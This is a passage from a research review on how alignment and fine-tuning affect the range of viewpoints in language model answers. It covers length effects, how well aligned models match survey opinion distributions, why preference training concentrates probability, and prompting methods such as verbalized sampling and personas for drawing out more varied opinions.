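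### How much of it is length

Llama 2 Chat's answers to the controversies are 11 times as long as the base model's. The base model's five answers to a question total about 185 words, less than half the length of one chat answer. A fair test of whether the chat model combines several base answers into one would have to compare each chat answer with about 11 base answers, or ask both models for the same number of words.

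For someone who asks a chatbot once, this hardly matters, because a long answer that sets out both sides covers them, whatever made it long. Length matters more for explaining the result, because fine-tuning might teach a model to look for opposing views or just to keep writing until it reaches them. In the second case, a developer who trained the same model to be brief could lose the extra viewpoints.

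Length also affects the similarity scores. Suppose answers draw their words at random from 500 relevant stems. Two answers with 20 stems each would share fewer than one on average and have a similarity of about 0.02. Two answers with 150 stems each would share an average of 45 and have a similarity of about 0.18, even though their contents are just as random.

This can't fully explain the rise in similarity. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers averaged 98 words and Mistral base's 103, but their similarity scores were 0.45 and 0.17. The comparison is imperfect because the models come from different families, but fine-tuned models evidently can be more uniform without being longer. Comparing the viewpoints in this pair's answers would also have been useful, but Lake and colleagues report stance labels only for the three versions of Llama 2, so we can't tell whether a fine-tuned model that writes 98 words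 still gives both sides.

The extra words probably add some information. In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) criticise earlier comparisons of base and fine-tuned models for ignoring length. They measured how predictable each successive word is in sentence completion, mathematics, coding and stories. Base models' longer outputs were often more predictable per word than their shorter ones, a sign of redundancy, while fine-tuned models' longer outputs mostly stayed informative. They didn't study contested questions, and a paragraph can be informative without adding a viewpoint.

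### Scores against a list of values

Two other studies compared base and fine-tuned models using a reference set, which avoids the crude "both" label. Neither was designed to test Lake and colleagues' claim. *VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,649 health situations, each listed with about seven relevant values. For refusing vaccination, these include health, autonomy and the duty to protect others. *Modular Pluralism* used 3,132 situations on more general topics from ValuePrism, the collection of values that GPT-4 wrote. Both studies used an entailment model to calculate the percentage of the listed values that a response expressed.

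| Model | Health: base | Health: fine-tuned | Health: base, asked for diverse views | General: base | General: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.6 | 20.8 | 22.7 | 20.1 | 16.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 14.5 | 19.4 | 26.3 | – | – |
| Llama 2 70B | 15.9 | 20.8 | 23.9 | – | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 13.2 | 18.9 | 16.0 | 16.2 | 21.3 |
| Gemma 7B | 23.1 | 38.6 | 28.1 | 17.2 | 26.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20.8 | 32.4 | 27.5 | – | – |
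| Qwen 2.5 14B | 21.9 | 31.3 | 23.9 | – | – |
| ChatGPT | 12.7 | 26.7 | 17.4 | – | – |

On the health situations, the fine-tuned version covered more values in all eight pairs, by about nine percentage points on average. The ChatGPT pair is the least informative because OpenAI hasn't released a matching base model, so *Modular Pluralism* assumed that an older one, davinci-002, was close enough. The results are decent support for Lake and colleagues' main claim and extend it to models ten times the size of theirs.

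In the general situations, coverage rose for Llama 3 and Gemma but fell for Llama 2 7B, the model that Lake and colleagues studied. The conflict with the health results could be due to different situations and prompts, but neither study investigates it.

Simply asking for diverse perspectives also helped the base models a lot. When Shetty and colleagues did this, all three Llama 2 base models covered more values than their fine-tuned versions did with a plain prompt. This fits the view that the base model already contains much of the material. For the other five models, however, the fine-tuned versions still covered more values.

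Length could inflate these scores too. *Modular Pluralism* counts a value as covered if any sentence of the response implies it, so a longer response has more chances to match. Suppose the entailment model wrongly matches a given value to 0.4% of sentences. A three-sentence response would then have about a 1% chance of wrongly getting credit for that value, and a 25-sentence response would have nearly a 10% chance. That difference is about as large as the average gain on the health situations. The 0.4% rate is only an illustration. Fine-tuning also doesn't raise the score automatically, since Llama 2 7B's score fell on the general situations. But the scores aren't adjusted for length, and they don't measure validity.

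### No replication on current models

Nobody appears to have repeated Lake and colleagues' test of single answers on the base and fine-tuned versions of a 2025 or 2026 model. The health study is from 2025, but it tested models from 2024 or earlier. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, still supports the claim with a 2024 argument that longer conversational answers typically include a few perspectives.

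The rise in similarity between answers is much better established. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compares the base and fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The researchers grouped ten answers to each question by similarity of wording. The base model's answers fell into 9.26 groups on average and the fine-tuned model's into 3.58. The researchers looked through the base answers and judged them meaningful, and they think fine-tuning suppresses real variety in favour of safe answers. That is a less favourable reading than Lake and colleagues'. However, grouping by wording doesn't measure how many opinions were lost.

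The size of the loss also depends on how developers fine-tune. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* compares three ways of training the same Olmo 3 base model. The first began with reasoning examples written by just two other models, and this stage removed 62% of the base model's variety across 15 tasks. The second began with examples from a broader mix of sources, which removed 38%, but later stages brought variety down to about the same level as in the first. The third used only automatic rewards, with no example answers, and removed 7%. Lake and colleagues tested finished chat models, so their results can't show which part of the training brings the viewpoints together.

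The Olmo 3 results include questions from PRISM, the collection of people's own prompts that OvertonBench also draws on. The reasoning version lost 78% of its variety on these questions, but its answers to the same question still contradicted one another more often than they agreed. Answers that all set out the full range of views should seldom contradict one another, so the model may still have been taking sides. But the researchers can't tell whether the contradictions reflect different stances or incoherence, and their measures compare whole answers without counting the views in each one.

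A direct test would not be difficult, because Olmo 3 and Qwen3 both have public base versions. Researchers could ask the base and fine-tuned versions of each model for answers of about 200 words, score them for coverage and validity against the same reference set, and have people check a sample of the judge's decisions. But recent base models may have seen many chatbot-style answers in their initial training. Fortier and colleagues suspect this of Qwen3, which needed less prompting than the other models to give uniform answers. A small difference between the two versions could therefore mean that the base model had already learned to write like an assistant.

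## How well aligned models reproduce the spread of human opinion

Aligned models tend to put more views into one answer than their base models do, but when made to choose a single option, they usually match the spread of human opinion less well. Most of the evidence comes from survey questions, because pollsters have already recorded how people answer them.

### From a survey question to a distance

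The researcher gives the model a question with lettered options and records the probability it assigns to each letter as its next word. The researcher then divides each probability by the total for all the letters to get the model's distribution over the options, and compares this distribution with the survey percentages.

The most common measure of the gap is the Jensen-Shannon distance. Let pᵢ be the share of people who choose option i, qᵢ the model's probability for it, and mᵢ the average of the two. Then

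distance = √( ½ Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/mᵢ) )

The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 0.83 when they don't overlap at all. Some researchers leave out the square root, which gives smaller numbers, and call the result a divergence.

Suppose 70% of the public answers yes and 30% answers no. An overconfident model gives yes a probability of 0.98, and an undecided model gives it 0.5. For the overconfident model, the averages are 0.84 and 0.16, the two sums are 0.061 and 0.109, and the distance is √0.085, or 0.29. For the undecided model, the averages are 0.6 and 0.4, the sums are 0.022 and 0.020, and the distance is √0.021, or 0.14.

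The undecided model scores twice as well as the overconfident one, even though the overconfident model favours the majority answer and the undecided one contains no information about public opinion. If the public were split 97 to 3, the overconfident model would score 0.02 and the undecided one 0.41, where lower is better. The measure therefore penalises a model for being confident when people are divided, or undecided when they agree.

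### The first comparisons

In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues compared language models' answers to questions from Pew's American Trends Panel with those of Americans. In the two model families they tested both before and after alignment, Jurassic and GPT-3, the aligned versions' answers were less similar to the public's. Also in 2023, Durmus and colleagues assembled GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions from many countries. They tested only aligned models, which concentrated their probability on a few options where people's answers were more spread out.

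In their 2024 paper, Sorensen and colleagues extended these comparisons using 741 GlobalOpinionQA questions and a 120-item personality questionnaire. They began each prompt with three answered sample questions to get the base models to choose an option. They averaged the results over five versions of the prompt, with the sample answers chosen at random.

The table shows the distances from the US public. For the last two columns, the researchers randomly reassigned each model's probabilities among the options. This preserves how spread out the probabilities are but removes information about which answers are popular.

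| Base model and aligned version | Base | Aligned | Base, scrambled | Aligned, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA and Alpaca | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| LLaMA and Tulu | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B and its chat version | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Llama 2 13B and its chat version | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 7B and its instruction-tuned version | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
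| GPT-3 (davinci-002) and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

Every aligned model matched the US public's answers less closely than its base model did, and the same was true for Japan and Germany. The only exception in the experiment was on the personality questionnaire, where GPT-3.5 Turbo was closer to human answers than davinci-002 was (a distance of 0.44 versus 0.60). Sorensen and colleagues advise caution about this comparison because the two models may not be a true aligned and base pair.

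The scrambled results suggest that the gap comes mostly from differences in confidence. For Llama 2 and Gemma, even the scrambled base model was closer to the public than the intact aligned model. In every pair, scrambling also moved the aligned model away from the public at least as much as it moved the base model, so the aligned models had apparently kept information about which answers are popular. Sorensen and colleagues conclude more cautiously that spread explains some, but perhaps not all, of the similarity to people.

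The base models also failed to match the public, because their answers were too spread out. Entropy, which is higher when answers are more spread out, was 0.99 for the US public, 1.19 to 1.40 for the base models, and 0.51 to 0.81 for all the aligned models except Alpaca, at 1.15. Most of the aligned models' answers were too concentrated, which the distance penalizes more heavily than too much spread when people are divided, as the 70/30 example shows.

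### Where people agree and where they are divided

Feng and colleagues separated these two cases in *Modular Pluralism* using MoralChoice, a set of scenarios that each offer two actions. In the clear scenarios, nearly everyone would choose the same action, so the target was a probability of 1 for that action. In the ambiguous scenarios, the target was an even split. The table gives the distance from these targets.

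| Model | Clear: base | Clear: aligned | Ambiguous: base | Ambiguous: aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.216 | 0.012 | 0.138 | 0.393 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.179 | 0.008 | 0.155 | 0.459 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.362 | 0.586 | 0.091 | 0.289 |

For Llama 3 and Gemma, alignment nearly eliminated the error on clear cases and roughly tripled it on ambiguous ones. Feng and colleagues report the same pattern for ChatGPT. If they used natural logarithms, as their figures suggest, a model's distance from an even split can be at most 0.465. Gemma's 0.459 therefore means it gave nearly all the probability to one action in nearly every dilemma.

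Llama 2 7B got worse on both kinds of scenario after alignment. On the clear cases, the aligned version did worse than a model that always gave each action a probability of 0.5, which would score about 0.46. It must often have given the higher probability to the action that people reject, perhaps because it was biased towards one option letter.

A weakness of this test is that Feng and colleagues assumed an even split as the target for every ambiguous scenario instead of asking people. Real opinion on some scenarios may be split 70 to 30 or more unevenly. The assumption favors a base model that is undecided about everything. Still, a model that is nearly certain would be a poor match for any real division of opinion.

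### Why preference training concentrates probability

Training penalises a base model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what the writer wrote. If 70% of writers say yes and 30% say no, the average penalty is lowest when the model gives yes a probability of 0.7. Sorensen and colleagues argue that this objective encourages a model to match the proportions in its training data, and that alignment methods do not.

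In preference training, developers usually fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers. They then adjust the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from its starting point. In theory, the best the model can do is

new odds = old odds × exp(difference in reward / β)

Suppose a model gives two answers equally often, and 60% of raters prefer the first. A standard reward model turns that preference into a reward difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If β is 1, the trained model gives the first answer 60% of the time. If β is 0.1, a common setting, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives the first answer 98% of the time.

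The reward may also be least reliable on contested questions. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests. Scores from reward models and LLM judges correlated less strongly with the average human rating when raters disagreed about the answers, and also when the answers being compared were of similar quality. Reward models and LLM judges may therefore favour one of two equally good answers arbitrarily, and training then amplifies that preference.

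Training on example answers can also move a model's answers away from those of the US public, even without preference training. Tulu's developers trained it only on example answers, and it moved about as far as models that also had preference training. This agrees with the Olmo 3 results on variety, where training on example answers alone removed much of the base model's range.

### Newer models and open answers

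*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B on seven datasets, ranging from opinion surveys to random draws from an urn. The aligned version was further from the target in 20 of the 21 comparisons. The exception was Llama on the urn draws, although the paper describes the result as holding on every task. On GlobalOpinionQA, alignment roughly tripled the divergence for Gemma and Qwen and increased it by half for Llama.

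The method favors base models. Without examples in the prompt, they put only about half their probability on the listed options, and the researchers rescaled that half to add up to 1. Someone who sampled from these models would get many replies that weren't among the listed options.

A more general objection is that the probabilities a model assigns to answer letters may be a poor guide to what it writes when it answers freely. Models can favour an option because of its position or label. The scores also depend heavily on the set-up. In *Modular Pluralism*, the prompts asked models to take a country into account, and the base and aligned versions of Llama 2 13B were about equally far from public opinion on GlobalOpinionQA (0.329 and 0.322). Sorensen and colleagues had found a large difference between the same two models, using different prompts and fewer questions.

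*Emulate or Estimate?* addresses this objection by having models answer in their own words. The researchers asked three pairs of base and aligned models 59 Pew questions about the economy. The models replied as interview participants, sometimes as members of a particular group, such as Republicans or Protestants. An LLM judge then assigned each reply to one of Pew's four options. The table gives the average total variation distance from the real answers. For comparison, giving each option a probability of 0.25 scores 0.271.

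| Model | Base | Aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 |

The base model was closer than the aligned model to the group's spread of opinion in all 21 comparisons of a model pair and a group, so the main finding does not depend on multiple-choice letters. However, the base models were closer than the uniform guess in only 11 of the 21, though this rose to 20 on a measure that gives partial credit for choosing a neighbouring option.

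Base models shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while aligned models roughly doubled them, an exaggeration the researchers link to stereotyping. All the models were role-playing survey participants, so the experiment doesn't show what a chatbot says in its own voice, when it might set out several views.

The problem may be getting worse. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models predict individual responses in hundreds of psychology experiments with about 208,000 participants. Base models improved from one generation of Qwen to the next, but the loss from instruction training grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The effects are small, and most of the experiments don't concern opinions.

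Binz and colleagues also found that an aligned model's most likely response matched people's less often than the base model's did, which suggests that overconfidence isn't the whole problem. This conflicts somewhat with the scrambling results, but the tasks are very different. Many of the experiments involve reasoning errors that developers deliberately train models not to make.

### Sameness in open-ended answers

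The same narrowing may affect open-ended requests. Jiang and colleagues gave 25 models 100 such requests from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 answers per model to each. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to a request had an average embedding similarity above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. The researchers call this an "Artificial Hivemind" and leave open whether alignment, shared training data or something else causes it.

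Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these similarities lack a proper baseline. Jiang and colleagues' reference range of 0.1 to 0.2 comes from randomly paired answers. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same request.

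Not all of it does, since the answers in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as these pairs did. A comparison with human answers to the same requests would settle the matter, but Jiang and colleagues did not collect any. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot but suspected that chatbots wrote most of the submissions.

Yang and colleagues compared model responses with human ones, but on creative tasks rather than contested questions. At the higher of two temperatures, their five aligned models covered about half of the human responses in word association, Harry Potter fan fiction and new uses for objects. A second group of people covered more than the models did, and the gap was largest for unusual responses. The fan fiction passages that the models missed were more likely than those they covered to have characters from outside the series or fragmentary prose.

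If opinions behave the same way, rare views would disappear first. But Yang and colleagues didn't test base models, so their results can't show how much of the loss is due to alignment.

They also found that pooling the five models helped less with each model added and never reached the human level. Pooling may work better on contested questions. On OvertonBench, the eight models together covered far more of the opinion clusters than the best single model did, so asking a second chatbot may still turn up a view the first left out.

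### Training and prompting that narrow the gap

Raising the temperature flattens the probabilities without changing their order, so it should help if overconfidence is the main fault. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, tried this on Pew questions with an aligned Llama model of only one billion parameters. Jo used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move along an ordered list of options.

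The average distance was 0.22 at first and 0.17 with the best single temperature for all questions. Fine-tuning on survey answers brought it to 0.13 on new questions, so adjusting the temperature achieved about half the improvement of fine-tuning. But fine-tuning can have side effects. The model lost some of its creative ability when Jo trained it on answers from the game show *Family Feud*.

*Spectrum Tuning* applies a similar idea to more than 90 tasks. Each training example describes a task and then lists many answers, such as one person's replies to a survey or repeated draws from a random process. The model is trained to predict only the answers. Because several answers could validly come next, its predictions score best when the probability of each answer matches how often it occurs. The table gives the divergence on GlobalOpinionQA, which was held out of training.

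| Model | Base | Aligned | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

Across the seven datasets, the tuned models beat their base models in 10 of 21 comparisons, tied in 10 and lost in one. They also put more than 90% of their probability on valid options. Tuning normally started from the base model, but starting from the aligned version gave the same average divergence (0.069). So aligned models seem to retain information about the spread of answers that their usual output doesn't show. The tuned models generally do worse on standard tests of ability, so they can't replace ordinary assistants.

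Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, narrow the gap through prompting alone. For each question and country, a language model picks relevant characteristics from a short list that includes age, gender, education and religion. The system combines these into groups, removes implausible combinations, and writes a persona and several perspectives for each group. A model then answers the question once from each perspective, and the system averages the resulting probabilities within each group and then across groups.

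On GlobalOpinionQA, Qwen3 14B had a distance of 0.41 when the prompt named only the country and 0.28 with this method. Modular Pluralism, which uses several small models trained on different communities' writing, scored 0.34. Across four models and two sets of questions, this method's distances were 8.4% to 26.4% lower than Modular Pluralism's.

It is less clear that the method works by representing real groups. Counting every group equally gave a slightly smaller distance on GlobalOpinionQA than weighting groups by their share of the population (0.276 against 0.284 for Qwen3 14B). If the simulated groups answered like the real ones, population weights should have done better. Wu and colleagues attribute the result to less accurate predictions for the larger groups. Another likely factor is that averaging many confident but conflicting answers flattens the distribution, whoever the answers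 are supposed to represent.

Fine-tuning on real survey answers can work better than Demographic Pluralism, but not reliably. It lowered Mistral 7B's distance on unseen questions to 0.22, compared with 0.29 for Demographic Pluralism, but did worse than Demographic Pluralism on the other three models.

### Whether an adviser should mirror opinion

Failing to match the spread of human opinion is arguably not a fault in a chatbot that gives advice. Sorensen and colleagues themselves point out that a model that matches a population's opinions will repeat the harmful ones as often as people hold them. If 3% of people approved of cruelty, for example, the chatbot would approve of it in 3% of conversations, which would benefit nobody. They also say that randomness is unwelcome where a model's behaviour needs tight control.

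This objection seems right, so a model's advice shouldn't be distrusted just because the model is far from public opinion. But the objection doesn't justify near-certainty about a dilemma on which people are divided. To correct this for someone who asks only once, the model should set out both sides rather than vary its answer at random.

An adviser needs to know how opinion is divided to say how much support each view has, and aligned models are fairly good at estimating this. *Emulate or Estimate?* also asked models to state the percentages directly. The aligned model was more accurate than its base model in two of the three pairs. Claude Opus 4.6, which has no public base version, did best, with an average total variation distance of 0.142. This means it put about 14 percentage points on the wrong options, roughly half the error of a uniform guess. Such estimates are accurate enough to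 distinguish a lopsided split from an even one, but not to replace a poll.

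## Experiments in drawing many opinions from a model

An aligned model tends to repeat itself, but it can usually produce many more opinions than it puts into one answer. Researchers have tried to draw out these opinions by changing the prompt, and by having the model speak as invented people who answer separately or talk to one another. Most of these experiments collect opinions over many calls and measure how varied the collection is, so their scores don't measure how well a single answer covers the range of viewpoints.

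### Asking for the reasons behind an opinion

People often disagree because they care about different things. One person judges assisted death by personal freedom, another by the risk of pressure on the old. Hayati, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can We Extract Diverse Perspectives from Large Language Models?*, built a prompt on this idea. For each opinion, the model has to give a stance, the criteria behind it (a word or short phrase for what the person cares about) and an explanation. A version for assisted death might read:

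> Statement: Doctors should be allowed to help a dying patient end their life.
> List every opinion you can think of that somebody might hold about this. Mark each one "agree" or "disagree", name the value or concern behind it in a word or two, and then explain the person's reasoning.

The researchers usually put one worked example before the request, another statement with five opinions on each side. They compared this prompt with a free-form version that left out only the criteria. The test statements were 500 social norms, such as that it's good to be a hard worker, and 67 claims from Change My View, a Reddit forum for debate. The table gives the average distance between the embeddings of a model's reasons, so a higher number means more varied reasons.

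| Model | Norms: free-form | Norms: criteria | Debates: free-form | Debates: criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.388 | 0.392 | 0.370 | 0.378 |
| GPT-4o | 0.353 | 0.355 | 0.348 | 0.376 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.315 | 0.320 | 0.316 | 0.312 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.287 | 0.310 | 0.237 | 0.283 |
| Mixtral | 0.266 | 0.319 | 0.135 | 0.191 |
| GPT-3 | 0.195 | 0.267 | 0.153 | 0.205 |
| GPT-4, no worked example | 0.318 | 0.289 | 0.267 | 0.241 |

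With a worked example in the prompt, asking for criteria raised the score in 11 of 12 comparisons, but most of the benefit went to weaker models. GPT-4's score rose by 2% or less. Without an example, asking for criteria made GPT-4's reasons about 9% less varied, and Hayati and colleagues suspect that the request confused the model. Since the benefit shrinks as models get stronger, asking for criteria would probably add little with a 2026 model.

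The worked example helped GPT-4 much more than the criteria did. It raised the free-form score from 0.318 to 0.388 on the norms and from 0.267 to 0.370 on the debates. The example's length also seems to have influenced how much GPT-4 wrote, since the model gave 6.8 opinions on average without an example and 9.9 with one, close to the ten in the example. But five examples produced less variety than one, apparently because the models copied them too closely.

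### Where new opinions run out

Hayati and colleagues then tested how many different opinions GPT-4 could give before repeating itself. In what they call step-by-step recall, the model gives one opinion, then is given its own output and adds more until it reaches a set total. The totals ranged from 2 to 20 in steps of three. GPT-4 also grouped criteria with similar meanings into clusters, so that "joy" and "happiness" counted once. Two people checked 1,159 of these clusters and agreed that about 81% were coherent.

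On a typical social norm, the model reached eight clusters of criteria for agreeing and seven for disagreeing. When judging whether a text was hate speech, it reached only four for "hate" and five for "not hate", although it could give up to 20 opinions. The researchers call this a saturation point and link it to how subjective the task is. That seems fair for hate speech but is less clear for other tasks, because the experiment stopped at 20 opinions and the researchers concede that the curves may not appear to have levelled off. When the model continued stories instead of judging statements, the median was 20 clusters, and more attempts would have raised it.

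For comparison, crowd-workers wrote as many opinions as they could on 167 of the same statements. GPT-4 picked out the criteria in these opinions and clustered them in the same way.

| Statements and stance | Clusters from people | Clusters from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Social norms, agree | 9.2 | 8.1 |
| Social norms, disagree | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Debate claims, agree | 10.6 | 7.9 |
| Debate claims, disagree | 11.0 | 8.3 |

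Hayati and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is roughly on par with people. The human figures evidently pool several workers, because one person usually produced fewer clusters than GPT-4, while two people together matched or beat it. The workers also had little reason to try hard, since they earned $2 for writing at least 30 opinions, with three or more per side on each of five statements.

Models and people can also reach similar totals with different criteria. GPT-4's most frequent criteria matched people's about 46% of the time for agreement with a norm and 40% for disagreement. When disagreeing, the models relied on freedom and autonomy, while people more often mentioned personal growth, cultural norms or honesty. The true overlap may be lower, since GPT-4 also worded the human criteria.

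Each of these clusters is a reason for taking a position, so eight clusters for agreeing would be a single view in a reference set that lists only verdicts.

### Asking for probabilities

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer prompting method in which the model writes several responses to a request, for example five, and gives a probability for each. The user can also restrict the model to unusual responses, such as those with a probability below 0.10.

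The method comes from a theory about why aligned models repeat themselves. Zhang and colleagues argue that the people who rate answers for training prefer familiar-sounding text, even when another answer is just as good. They tested this on 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. Raters tended to find the answer that was more probable under a base model more helpful.

This preference compounds in training. If two answers are equally good and raters reward familiarity with a strength of α, the earlier formula for preference training, with its penalty β for moving away from the starting model, becomes

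new odds = (old odds)^(1 + α/β)

Suppose a base model answers yes 70% of the time and no 30%, so the odds of yes are 2.33 to 1. The researchers estimated α at 0.57 for one base model. With that value and a β of 0.1, the exponent is 6.7 and the odds rise to about 290 to 1. The minority answer almost disappears, although nobody thought it was worse. The figure is only an illustration, because the estimate of α depends on the rating scale and on how the researchers measured predictability.

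Zhang and colleagues' remedy relies on the trained model still favouring the most typical response to any request. A request for one joke gets the most typical joke, while a request for several jokes with probabilities gets a typical spread of jokes, which should be closer to the variety in the base model. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states with probabilities, its figures were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. Models asked for one state at a time kept naming California and Texas.

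In creative writing, the method increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 compared with asking for one piece at a time. On a poetry task with a 70-billion-parameter model, it kept about 67% of the base model's diversity, while the ordinary prompt kept 24%. Diversity increased more in more capable models.

Some of the benefit comes from asking for several responses at once. People rated how different pairs of outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Jokes scored 1.83 when the model wrote them separately, 2.93 when it wrote a list and 3.01 when it wrote a list with probabilities. For poems, the scores were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39, so most of the increase came from adding probabilities.

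*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), however, finds that verbalized sampling does about as well as a plain request for all the answers, or worse. On simple questions with up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o's coverage was 92.8% with the plain request and 77.6% with the original verbalized-sampling prompt. But the original prompt puts its request in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message, and a plain request placed there did no better, at 76.3%. The position or wording of the request therefore seems to matter more than the probabilities.

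Zhang and colleagues didn't test contested moral or political questions. The method might well bring out more positions on assisted death, but the probabilities would be hard to interpret. At best they would show how common a view is in the model's training text, which can differ a lot from how many people hold it. Restricting the model to improbable responses could also lower validity, since a view can be improbable because hardly anyone would defend it.

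Another way to get variety without personas is to have a model think in several languages and pool the results. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this broadens coverage of cultural knowledge and value orientations.

### A controlled test of personas and discussions

Developers of simulated surveys and focus groups often make their personas more detailed and their set-ups more complicated at the same time, so it's hard to tell which change helped. In *More Is Not More*, Yao, an independent researcher, varied the two separately. In March and April 2026, Yao put 100 open-ended questions from real chatbot conversations, on subjects such as religion, gender and economic systems, to seven models. The experiment produced about 300,000 responses and cost roughly $600.

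Twenty invented Americans appeared at increasing levels of detail:

- **None:** the model had only the usual instruction to be a helpful assistant.
- **Role:** one sentence gave an occupation, such as elementary school teacher.
- **Basic:** the teacher became Sarah Johnson, a 34-year-old Black woman in Atlanta.
- **Mid:** the description added education, income, marriage, religion and politics, for about 60 words in total.
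- **Pro:** a life story of about 150 words followed.

Yao crossed these five levels with three ways of collecting answers. In single calls, each person answered once. In repeated questioning, each person answered and was then asked twice what else they thought. In discussions, five people spoke in three rounds and could read everything said so far. Yao ran all 15 combinations on six of the models, but only some of them on GPT-5.4-mini to save money.

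DeepSeek V3.2 then extracted the atomic opinions, keeping judgements, causal claims and recommendations and leaving out plain facts, practical tips, self-descriptions and empty hedges. This made the formats more comparable, because 40.5% of replies in discussions contained phrases acknowledging another speaker, compared with 1.5% in single calls. When a second model repeated the extraction on 20 questions, the two models often picked out different opinions from the same response but ranked the conditions almost identically (a correlation of 0.99). The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the exact number of opinions.

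The main measure was mean pairwise distance, the average difference in meaning between pairs of opinions. The table averages it over the six models tested on every combination.

| Persona | Single calls | Repeated questioning | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.603 | 0.655 | 0.642 |
| Role | 0.667 | 0.726 | 0.709 |
| Basic | 0.664 | 0.709 | 0.697 |
| Mid | 0.667 | 0.713 | 0.696 |
| Pro | 0.684 | 0.730 | 0.717 |

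On these averages, a one-sentence occupation accounts for 78% of the gain from no persona to a full life story in single calls, and about 90% in the other two formats. Adding an occupation increased variety for all seven models. Adding names, ages and races to the occupation didn't reliably help, and in single calls it clearly reduced variety for Gemini, Kimi and GPT-5.4-mini. Life stories restored some of the lost variety. Llama was an exception, gaining about as much from the later details as from the occupation.

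Yao suggests that a job title brings up a broad range of associations, while demographic details push the model towards a stereotype. But the Role prompt also ended by telling the model to respond from that perspective, and the Basic prompt, as printed, has no such instruction. Some of Role's advantage over Basic may come from that instruction.

A larger doubt is whether occupations bring out new opinions or just new subject matter, which also increases variety as measured by embeddings. Asked why some men are uncomfortable with assertive women, the teacher with a full life story said that girls who speak up in class get called bossy. The embedding of that sentence will be some distance from the embedding of a general remark about gender roles, though both make much the same point.

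Yao's human evaluation partly tests this. People compared 42 matched pairs of responses without knowing how each had been produced, and chose the response in each pair with the broader range of viewpoints, ignoring biographical detail. They preferred Role to Basic in 38% of judgements and Basic to Role in 29%, a difference that is consistent with the main result but not statistically significant. They also preferred Role to Pro more often than the reverse (44% against 27%), although Pro did better on the distance measures for most models. The raters didn't compare Role with responses generated without a persona, so the human evaluation doesn't test the study's largest effect.

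### More variety between answers, fewer opinions in each

Personas also reduced the number of opinions in each answer. In single calls, the models gave an average of 338 opinions per question across 20 answers without a persona, or about 17 per answer, and 204 with a full life story, or about 10 per answer. Llama's figure without a persona looks suspiciously high, but the average still falls by a third when Llama is excluded. Without a persona, a model mentions many considerations in each answer but mostly repeats them across answers, while a model with a persona mentions fewer that differ more from those of other personas. Someone simulating a survey would want the persona answers, but a person who asks only once might get more from an answer without a persona.

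This matters for one of Yao's best-known findings, that cheap changes to the prompt hardly help. Four of them, tried without personas, gave these average gains in mean pairwise distance:

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Mentioning that respondents vary in age, race, income and so on | 0.002 |
| Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 | 0.002 |
| Asking the model to consider diverse perspectives | 0.007 |
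| Giving each call one of five personality descriptions | 0.025 |
| *For comparison: giving each call an occupation* | 0.064 |

A higher temperature more than doubled coverage in Yang and colleagues' creative tasks, but they started from 0.3, and their outputs didn't each contain a dozen or more opinions. These differences may explain the apparent conflict with the temperature result. The opening sentences of Yao's long answers were almost word for word the same at the two temperatures.

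The instruction to consider diverse perspectives had slightly more effect than its distance score suggests. With Llama excluded because of its odd baseline, the instruction raised the number of opinions by about 10%, and all five remaining models produced more clusters of opinion. Mean pairwise distance doesn't capture the addition of more views of the same general kind. The instruction may therefore be worth including for someone who wants one many-sided answer, though these figures don't show whether the extra opinions were reasonable.

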